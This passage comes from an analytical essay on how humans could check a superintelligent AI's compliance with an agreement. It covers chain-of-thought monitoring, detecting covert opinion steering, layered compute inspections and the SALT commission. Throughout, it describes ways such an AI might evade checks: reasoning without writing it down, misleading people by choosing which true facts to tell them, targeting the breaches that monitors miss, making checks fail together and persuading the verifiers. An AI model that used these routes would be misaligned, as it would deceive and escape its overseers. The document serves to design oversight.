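An AI could also try to make its thinking easy to follow so that humans would believe it. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested a way to train models for this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A strong model solved school maths problems, sometimes in a "helpful" role that rewarded correct solutions and sometimes in a "sneaky" role that rewarded wrong ones that looked right. A much weaker model learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became easier for people to check in a short time, though the model lost some accuracy. These models are now far out of date, and the researchers could score the solutions because they knew the right answers.

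Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring this text for signs of intended misbehaviour as promising but possibly fragile. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for it to work. The model must need to write out its reasoning to do complex work, the text must be readable, and it must match the computation the model actually performs. The monitor must also catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than it could by watching actions alone.

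The first condition is similar to the reason telemetry was trustworthy. A model that needs written reasoning to do its work cannot easily fill that reasoning with lies without harming the work. This constraint disappears if the model can think without writing, because it can then write anything without affecting its work.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported some good news: leading models had little ability to control what their written reasoning showed. By the end of the year the evidence was considerably worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training increase models' control over what they write. It calls its measures of these abilities imperfect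 proxies but concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September while acknowledging a "substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning could be monitored. Google DeepMind said its newest model was also harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning remained legible.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reached a similar conclusion in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that no other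 method can yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

Training may reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that was informative about their answers. This improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful for it. The method also avoids training models against a monitor, which can teach them to hide their intentions. But it rewards reasoning that helps predict a model's output, and a superintelligence planning to break an agreement years later could write reasoning that accurately predicted its compliant output until then.

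Like interpretability, written reasoning would be more useful for finding a superintelligence's breaches than for ruling them out, unless humans knew that the AI could not think hard without writing. A sincere AI could offer to run only on such a design, giving up some speed and ability. Davies and Bearman recommend letting qualified outsiders examine a model's architecture for much the same reason. As described earlier, humans would still have trouble confirming which program was running and finding hidden computers.

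## Checking that humans are not being manipulated

People have to weigh any evidence that an AI is trustworthy, and the AI might influence how they weigh it. The fourth term of the example agreement forbids the AI from covertly steering human opinion. This term is unusually hard to check because opinions change all the time. An AI that answers questions for billions of people will change many of their views even if it is completely honest, so the parties must first agree on which changes would count as a breach.

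### Three definitions of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion, which relies on force or threats, and from rational persuasion, which relies on reasons. They disagree about what defines manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main accounts and gives counterexamples to each.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as *hidden influence*, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Nagging is a counterexample, since it seems manipulative but is obvious to the person being nagged. This matters little if the agreement bans only hidden influence. The agreement could require the AI to publish a list of every topic on which it tries to change people's minds, and treat attempts on any other topic as a breach. To detect unlisted attempts, humans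 could tell a random half of the AI's users how it chooses what to show them. If the influence works only while it is hidden, it should affect those users less than the rest.

This test might miss a lot, because people may discount a source they consider hostile but not one they merely know is an AI. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that AI-written messages about policy moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, whether or not a label said AI wrote them. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that ChatGPT persuaded people less after they read that its training data favoured the party they opposed.

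Another account defines manipulation as influence that *bypasses reason*. Read literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising, but a looser reading also covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. The account still suggests a useful test, in which one group gets the AI's arguments as a plain list and another gets them in the AI's usual form. If the second group's views change more, the difference comes from the delivery, and the agreement could limit it. The limit would have to allow some difference, because an honest teacher is also more convincing in conversation than on paper.

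The *trickery* account holds that a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty state of mind. In Robert Noggle's version, this could be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this account the most influential one but rejects it. Trickery is the easiest of the three to check, because humans can sample the AI's statements and look for false ones. But philosophers disagree about whether the belief must actually be false or whether the manipulator only has to think it is. The first standard would count honest mistakes as breaches, while the second would require humans to find out what the AI really believes, which is the problem in the example of the vault with the fooled camera.

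### How far AI can move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The experiments covered 707 issues and more than 91,000 conversations. Ratings shifted by an average of 9.4 points compared with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The paper estimates that a model set up for maximum persuasion would shift people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

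The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims a model made, which explained 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than 1 point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, when researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

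A study published in *Nature* the same week tested chatbots during real election campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot raised support for its candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than the average political advertisement does. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots shifted opposition voters by about 10 points in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

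By 2026, AI could persuade people in writing better than the best human debaters could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations in which AI models competed with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Practising against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results, but the AI lost its lead over them when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. People were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were false.

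Most of the persuasive effect fades. After a month, about a third remained in the American election study and 36% to 42% in the 2025 British experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

But these figures describe a single conversation, and many people would talk to a superintelligence every day. Suppose the AI shifts people's opinions by 0.2 points a week, and 40% of each shift remains after a month. Their opinions would then settle about one point from where they would otherwise be. If a small part of each shift lasted much longer, as the ten-month results suggest, the total would keep growing.

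### Influence that people do not notice

Participants in the American election study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Research on writing assistants is closer to covert steering. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted both what they wrote and the views they reported afterwards.

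Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published a larger study in 2026 with 2,582 participants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan 2026) describes its two experiments. In one, people wrote about standardised school tests while software suggested phrases in favour of them. On a five-point scale, their views ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than those of people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. A group that read the same arguments as a list shifted less, so part of the effect came from presenting them as suggestions during writing.

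Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them, and about three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. The researchers did not measure how long the effect lasted, and the AI assistants used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now far out of date.

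These results count against any check that relies on people to report that they have been manipulated. The researchers still detected the shift easily, because they could compare the assistant's users with people who had not used it.

### Detecting a one-point shift

Humans could set up the same comparison for a superintelligence:

1. Before the AI becomes available, ask a random sample of people a fixed list of questions and store their answers. This is the *baseline*.
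2. Choose at random who may use the AI. Keep it away from everyone else in the sample, who form the *control group*.
3. Ask the same questions again a year later.
4. Compare how far opinion has moved in each group.

Both groups see the same news and live through the same recessions, so a difference between them is evidence of the AI's influence. Detecting a small difference takes a very large sample, however. If a share *p* of people agree with a statement and the AI shifts that share by *d*, the number of people needed in each group is about

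*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*².

The values of *z* come from the normal distribution. A false alarm rate of 5% gives *z*₁ = 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (which statisticians call 80% *power*) gives *z*₂ = 0.84. For a shift from 50% to 51%, *n* is 2.8² × 0.5 ÷ 0.01², or about 39,000 people. The table shows how *n* grows if humans set stricter requirements.

| What humans want to detect | People in each group |
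|---|---|
| A one-point shift, with 80% power and 5% false alarms | 39,000 |
| A half-point shift, with the same error rates | 157,000 |
| A one-point shift, with 99% power and 0.1% false alarms | 158,000 |
| A one-point shift on any of 100 questions, with a 5% chance of any false alarm | 93,000 |

It may be impractical to keep individuals away from the AI while their neighbours use it, so humans might have to assign whole towns to use the AI or go without it. People in the same town tend to think alike, so each extra person surveyed there adds less information. If humans surveyed 1,000 people per town, and differences between towns accounted for 1% of the variation in opinion, they would need about 11 times as many people as if they had assigned individuals, or some 430 towns in each group.

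The baseline reduces the number of people needed, because humans can compare each person's later answer with the earlier one. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.8 without any influence from the AI, the number would fall from 39,000 to about 14,000. Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded a baseline in their second experiment, asking for opinions weeks before anyone started writing.

A government could afford surveys of this size, but they would not protect the people an AI would most want to influence. Suppose 200 officials judge whether the AI is complying, and half of them agree to avoid the AI. With 100 people in each group and no baseline measurements, comparing the groups could detect a shift with 80% power only if it were about 20 percentage points or more.

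### Auditing samples of conversations

Humans could also examine what the AI says to people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this with 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation might give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. The audit had four steps:

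1. A small AI model discarded conversations with no bearing on these harms, such as purely technical ones.
2. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each harm, and looked for signs that the harm had actually happened.
3. The stronger model described what the user and the AI had done in each case.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group so that researchers could study the patterns without reading private conversations.

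The potential to distort someone's beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Signs that someone had actually adopted false beliefs and acted on them appeared in 0.048%, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to say so.

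Mostly the AI agreed too readily with what people already believed, for instance that a government agency was following them. This can be very harmful, but it doesn't involve the AI steering people towards a goal of its own. The accuracy checks were also fairly loose. The stronger model's rating was within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale a rating of "mild" is within one level of every rating except "severe".

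An AI that deliberately steered people would avoid saying anything an auditor would flag, so auditors would have to look for bias across many conversations. *IssueBench* (2025) tests for this with 2.49 million realistic requests for writing help, which combine 212 political issues with thousands of templates, such as a request for an essay or a song. A model that writes negatively about an issue in most of its responses is biased, even if each text looks reasonable. A superintelligence might recognise these test requests, so it would be safer to sample real conversations at random. If 52% of 10,000 sampled arguments favoured one side, the difference from an even split would be four standard deviations, which is very unlikely to arise by chance.

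### Misleading people with the truth

Fact-checking would not catch an AI that misleads people by choosing which true things to tell them. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Waldron that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

Suppose there are 20 true reports about whether it would be safe to raise the AI's power cap. Ten are encouraging, and each should double a reader's odds that raising the cap is safe. The other ten are worrying, and each should halve those odds. Someone who began undecided and read all 20 would still be undecided. But the AI shows each person only five reports, four encouraging and one worrying. An undecided reader who assumes these are a fair sample will end up 89% confident that raising the cap is safe.

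The AI cannot avoid choosing what to tell people, since nobody has time to hear everything. Defenders of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) similarly point out that doctors have to describe an operation in terms of either survival or death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a crowded train, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other but still may not deliberately push a rival out of the door. This seems right, but it makes purpose the deciding factor again, and humans cannot observe the AI's purpose.

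Auditors could find this steering by counting which reports the AI shows to thousands of people. But they would need to know that half of all the reports were worrying before they could call the selection unfair. They could check this for reports written by humans, but if the AI had done most of the research, it might be the only party that knew what it had left out. A 50–50 split is not always fair either, since on some questions nearly all the evidence supports one side.

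### When nobody is untouched

A control group is useful only if the AI has not influenced it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes AI-assisted writing as already pervasive in politics, law, academia and industry. A member of the control group who never used AI would still read articles and hear speeches that AI had helped to write.

If the control group receives a share *s* of the AI's influence second-hand, the measurable difference shrinks to (1 − *s*) of its true size, and the sample has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*)². With a true shift of one point and *s* at 80%, each group would need about 980,000 people. If everyone shared the same information, *s* would be 100% and no sample would be large enough, because the survey would find no difference between the groups whether or not the AI had any influence.

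Updates to the AI could provide a partial substitute. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that people outside the major AI companies have little insight into how those companies choose and alter their assistants' settings, or what the combined effects might be. The agreement could require each update to reach different regions in a random order, several months apart, so that humans could compare regions before and after they receive it. This could reveal the effect of an update but not a bias present from the start.

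Without a control group, comparing opinions with the baseline shows only that they have changed. Opinions often change for ordinary reasons, such as a war or a new generation of voters, and sometimes because people have learned something. For example, Waldron cites a study in which AI chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories. An agreement that treated every large change as a breach would punish the AI for helping people correct false beliefs.

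### Asking people whether they accept it

Another approach is to let the people who changed their minds judge whether they were manipulated. Auditors would choose some of them at random, show them what the AI had told them and what it had left out, and ask whether they were content to have been influenced that way. Someone who learned about a danger from the AI would probably say yes, but someone who discovered that it had withheld half of the evidence might not.

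Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got higher approval than average in the feedback users gave at the time. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Auditors should therefore wait until the consequences of a conversation are clear before asking people about it, and they should ask everyone in their sample instead of relying on complaints.

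If people see records of how an AI influenced them and refuse to endorse that influence, this is fairly strong evidence against the AI. Their approval is much weaker evidence in its favour, because the influence may have changed the standards they use to judge it. For example, someone whom the AI had gradually persuaded to trust its judgment over their own would probably approve. To allow for this, auditors could show the same records to people who had never discussed the topic with the AI. If these people objected much more often than those it had influenced, that would be a reason to investigate.

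### When the verifiers are the targets

All of these methods rely on people to interpret the results, and the AI may have influenced those people too. If it has completely succeeded in manipulating them, they will conclude that no manipulation is taking place.

The verifiers' report that all is well is weak evidence that the AI has not manipulated them. Suppose fully manipulated verifiers always give this report, while unmanipulated verifiers give it 95% of the time when there is nothing to find, and raise a false alarm otherwise. By Bayes' rule, an outsider who was 50% confident that the verifiers were unmanipulated would be about 49% confident after hearing the report. The verifiers' certainty would make no difference, since manipulated verifiers would be certain too.

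However, it may be hard for an AI to persuade every verifier. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI won over only 48% of the people who initially opposed its position. If 12 verifiers all had to agree before the AI was declared compliant, and each independently had a 48% chance of giving in, all 12 would do so about once in 6,700 attempts. But the experiments involved short conversations with today's models. If a superintelligence had years to work on each verifier and a 95% chance of persuading each one, all 12 would give in 54% of the time. Verifiers also read the same reports and talk to each other, so their failures would not be independent.

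*Sealed earlier judgments* would let people who had never met the AI help decide whether it had manipulated humans. Before the agreement was signed, a few thousand citizens could write down which changes of opinion they would find suspicious, such as a majority wanting to abolish the power cap. Several governments would keep the answers on paper. The AI could not change what these people had thought, but it could persuade their successors that they had been ignorant. Sometimes this would be true, since earlier generations have been wrong about many things, so the successors would have to decide which changes were improvements.

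*Isolated panels* could make that decision with less influence from the AI. Their members would live for a year or two without AI or any media that AI had helped to produce. With 1,000 people on the panel and 1,000 outside it, humans could detect differences of about 6 percentage points between the two groups. The panel would still need information about current events, and whoever selected that information could steer the members. Short summaries by human writers would at least keep out the large volume of claims that makes the AI so persuasive now. Isolation might also change people's opinions, and those who volunteered would probably be unusual already.

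*Decision rules fixed in advance* leave the least to the verifiers' judgment. For example, the agreement could freeze the power cap for two years whenever support for raising it grew 10 points more among the public than on the isolated panel. Nobody would have to establish why opinion had changed. The rule would sometimes penalise an AI that had honestly convinced people, and it would not cover opinions that nobody had thought to list. A public that the AI had manipulated might also repeal the rule. Requiring a long waiting period and the panel's consent would make repeal harder, but it would also make a bad rule harder to correct.

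This seems the strongest of the three remedies, because it relies on counting answers rather than on anyone's opinion of the AI. Like the others, it needs a baseline that the AI has not influenced. Opinions recorded in 2026 would include whatever effect AI-assisted writing has already had, and each year of delay would make the baseline less useful.

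## Combining the checks and reaching a verdict

No single check covers every way of breaking the agreement, so humans would need several. They would also have to decide what the combined results meant, including when the checks disagreed.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues designed a combination of this kind for agreements between states on AI. It has six layers:

1. Security features inside AI chips keep signed records of what the chips run.
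2. Network taps copy a sample of the data that passes between chips.
3. Sensors such as power meters measure the chips from outside, while trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes let staff report breaches in confidence.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. National intelligence agencies look for breaches without anyone's cooperation.

Each layer checks whether the declared computing ran as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are hidden ones. A violator has to defeat all six layers on only one of these questions, and would choose the one where detection was least likely. If the layers fail independently, and each misses 20% of breaches at declared sites but 70% of hidden data centres, a breach at a declared site would get past all six about once in 15,600 attempts (0.2⁶). A hidden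 data centre would get past them about 12% of the time (0.7⁶).

Baker and colleagues think governments could use, at short notice, the three layers that rely on people, but they expect that violators could get around the other three until researchers make substantial progress. Chip security has a mixed record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

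The layers that rely on people would lose much of their value against a superintelligence. They work because a large AI project involves many people who might reveal a violation. Google's paper on its first Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors. An AI that did its own engineering might need no human accomplices. Baker and colleagues suggest training automated engineers to report violations, but these would be unreliable informants if they were copies of the AI under suspicion.

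The other layers would also be weaker. A state that wants to tamper with chips needs people to do it, so whistleblowers help protect the technical checks. That protection disappears if the AI can do the tampering itself.

### When checks fail together

Suppose three checks each miss 20% of breaches. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same breach 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if half of each check's misses have one shared cause, such as a flaw in software that all three use, that flaw hides 10% of breaches from every check at once. The remaining misses rarely coincide and add about 0.1%, so the three checks together miss about 10% of breaches.

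| Share of each check's misses with a common cause | Breaches that three checks miss | Breaches that six checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

When half the misses have a common cause, doubling the number of checks barely reduces the misses. Reducing the share with a common cause from half to a tenth removes about three-quarters of the misses, even with only three checks.

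These figures apply to breaches that happen at random, but a superintelligence would choose its breach. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to exceed the power cap, and each of three independent checks misses 200 of them. About eight will get past all three. An AI that can identify those eight will escape detection every time, even though the checks fail independently. It could also make the checks fail together, for example by corrupting a supplier that all the inspectors use or by misleading the official who reads all their reports.

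Humans could make the results harder to fake by using instruments that rely on different physical principles. A false signal fed to a power meter will not change what a thermal camera records. Separate institutions with their own staff, software and suppliers would also help, though they might all still learn their methods from research the AI wrote.

Old instruments are useful because the AI could not have influenced their design. A mechanical electricity meter from the 1980s also has no software to hack. But old instruments are often less precise and eventually wear out, and the AI could still study how they work or tamper with them.

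*Secrecy* makes it harder for the AI to plan. If it knows about only two of the three checks above, it can find about 40 methods that defeat both, but it cannot tell which ones the third check would catch. Its chance of escaping detection falls from 100% to 20%. But fewer experts can test a secret check for mistakes. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some details to public scrutiny and keeping others secret. This seems sensible, although a superintelligence might deduce the secret details from what inspectors buy and where they travel.

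### What humans still have to trust

Suppose a child promises not to play a video game during exam week, and a parent locks the console in a safe with a timer. The safe is the *kernel*, the mechanism that does the checking, and the parent can test its lock and timer. The *context* is the set of assumptions that give the result its meaning. Here, the parent assumes that a locked safe means the child is not playing, which would be false if the child played at a friend's house or bought another console. The parent no longer has to trust the child's willpower, but still has to trust the safe and the assumptions.

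The parent could also install an app that sends an alert whenever someone starts the console. This adds a second kernel, but the context is the same, so both checks fail if the child plays at a friend's house.

Ten power meters on one cable have the same problem, because they all depend on there being no second cable. If humans are 99.9% sure of each meter but only 80% sure that the site has no other supply, adding meters cannot make them more than 80% sure of the site's total power use. A search for unexplained heat would help more, because it does not depend on knowing where the cables are.

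Engineers can take a kernel apart and test it, but the context includes everything around the kernel that could change what a reading means. A superintelligence that could not tamper with a sealed meter might still change much of the meter's surroundings.

### Deciding whether an alarm is real

More checks also produce more false alarms. If three independent checks each have a 5% false alarm rate, at least one will go off about 14% of the time when the AI is complying. Humans could require at least two alarms before concluding that the AI broke the agreement, which would cut the false alarm rate to about 0.7%. But if each check misses 20% of breaches, this rule would miss about 10% of them, compared with 0.8% if one alarm were enough.

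Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose the AI exceeds the power cap in one month out of 1,000, and a monthly check catches 99% of breaches but gives a false alarm in 1% of the other months. Over 100,000 months, the check would catch 99 of 100 breaches and raise 999 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. By Bayes' rule, a second alarm from an independent check of the same quality would raise the probability of a breach from 9% to 91%. The second alarm would add little if a heatwave had disturbed both instruments.

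Whether 9% is enough to act on depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability of a breach, *F* the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of missing a breach. Humans should declare a breach if

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and humans should wait for the second alarm. If missing a breach is 99 times worse, the threshold is 1%, and one alarm is enough.

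When a breach could be catastrophic, the rule can require humans to declare one every month, regardless of the readings. If missing a breach would be a million times worse than a false accusation, the threshold for declaring one is a probability of about one in a million. In the example, the probability of a breach would still be about one in 100,000 after a month without an alarm, which is above that threshold. In that case, humans should not have relied on checks of this quality.

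Humans can also respond to ambiguous findings without declaring a breach. Baker and colleagues list several options: asking for clarification, investigating the suspicious site, demanding more intrusive access, shutting down some or all of the computing during an investigation, and imposing partial penalties. Each has its own *F*. Asking a question has little downside, so a 9% chance of a breach would easily justify it, while a permanent shutdown might require much stronger evidence.

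People who start with different beliefs may still disagree after seeing the same evidence. SIPRI illustrates this with missile launchers that move among a larger number of shelters, some of which the owner opens at random for satellites to photograph. Suppose a treaty allows 100 launchers among 1,000 shelters, and the photographs show six launchers in 50 open shelters. The expected number would be 5 if the owner was complying and 7.5 if it had 150 launchers, so six fits both. An observer who began 90% sure of cheating would still be 89% sure, and one who began 10% sure would be 9% sure.

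Monitoring can add to suspicion. In an experiment that SIPRI describes, student supervisors could watch one worker closely but not another, and both workers produced the same amount. When the supervisors later had to choose which worker needed closer watching, almost all chose the one they had already watched, who might have worked only because of the supervision. An AI that complied under heavy monitoring would face the same doubt, which would be reasonable if the AI were strategic.

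### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a permanent body in 1972 to discuss ambiguous findings under their SALT agreements. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) explains that each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, who met in Geneva at least twice a year. The meetings were private so both sides could speak frankly about their weapons. The body could clarify misunderstandings and work out procedures, but it was not a court. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* says the president decided whether the United States would raise a possible violation.

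The Commission did useful work in its early years, and by June 1974 it had agreed on detailed procedures for dismantling and replacing weapons. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press account from the Carter years, describes a report by Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that drew largely on the Commission's proceedings. Vance found that the Soviets had fully exploited loopholes in SALT I but had not clearly violated it.

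However, the privacy of the Commission's discussions made it hard to reassure the public. The Carter administration released a summary of the issues discussed, and SIPRI reports that the Soviet reaction was fairly mild. But opponents of SALT still suspected that the government was withholding more damaging evidence.

The Commission became less effective as relations worsened. Everard finds in *Arms Control Discourse* that the first Reagan administration heavily downplayed its role and that public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. The Heritage Foundation complained in 1987 that the United States had brought violations to the Commission "with minimal results". One was the Krasnoyarsk radar. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* lists it on the agenda with complaints about encrypted missile data and a new missile. Under the U.S. State Department's *National Security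 Decision Directive 312* in 1988, American negotiators were to offer to work through other complaints, perhaps at a new session of the Commission, if the Soviets agreed to dismantle the radar.

The Commission kept meeting after the Soviet Union dissolved. Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997) records its 55th session, in which Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took part.

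The Commission seems to have worked well for technical questions that both governments wanted to settle, but poorly for a large violation that one of them was defending. Humans and an AI could use a similar body to discuss odd meter readings before anyone made a public accusation. But meeting twice a year would be far too slow if the AI's advantage could double in three months, so each question would need a deadline of perhaps a few days. The AI would also be much more persuasive than a Soviet diplomat, so it could submit its explanations in writing to the commissioners, who would give the officials deciding the case only the claims that inspectors could test.

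### The four terms

*Sunlight* is the easiest term to verify, although the layers that monitor chips do not help with it. A large loss of sunlight would show up in the output of solar farms, on old photographic light meters, and on radiometers in space. These checks have little in common, so fooling all of them would be very difficult.

The *power cap* resembles a limit on how much computing a party may own. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier of such a limit can ignore how the party uses its chips and only has to rule out hidden clusters. Ruling these out is also the hardest part of checking the power cap. Sealed meters can cover the declared sites, and the strongest check on hidden sites is probably to track chips from the factory to their destruction.

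The six layers could record much of what the AI did, but nobody has a reliable test for recognising a breach of the *ban on preparations* in those records. Humans would do better to count the things a takeover might require, such as rockets and chip factories. Even a perfect count would not rule out a plan that used only permitted equipment.

To help check the *ban on steering opinion*, network taps could preserve the AI's messages for auditors. The isolated panel, combined with decision rules fixed in advance, is probably the strongest check.

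If someone began 50% sure that the AI was complying, the table shows how sure they could reasonably be after a year of clean results. The chances of missing a breach are rough guesses, and the calculation ignores false alarms.

| Term | Strongest check | Main point of failure | Chance of missing a breach | Confidence in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight (large losses) | Independent light measurements | Detects shading only after it starts | 1% | 99% |
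| Power cap (declared sites) | Sealed meters and thermal cameras | A second power supply | 5% | 95% |
| Power cap (hidden sites) | Tracking chips | Chips the AI makes itself | 60% | 63% |
| No preparations | Counting rockets, factories and chips | Preparations that look like ordinary work | 95% | 51% |
| No steering of opinion | Comparing the public with an isolated panel | Influence on the panel or the judges | 70% | 59% |

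Confidence in the power cap as a whole can be no higher than the 63% for hidden sites, because the AI would need only one such site to break the cap. The table also assumes that the AI does not know which breaches the checks would miss. If it knew, the chance of missing a breach would approach 100% in every row except the first, and a year of clean results would leave confidence in those terms at about 50%, where it began.
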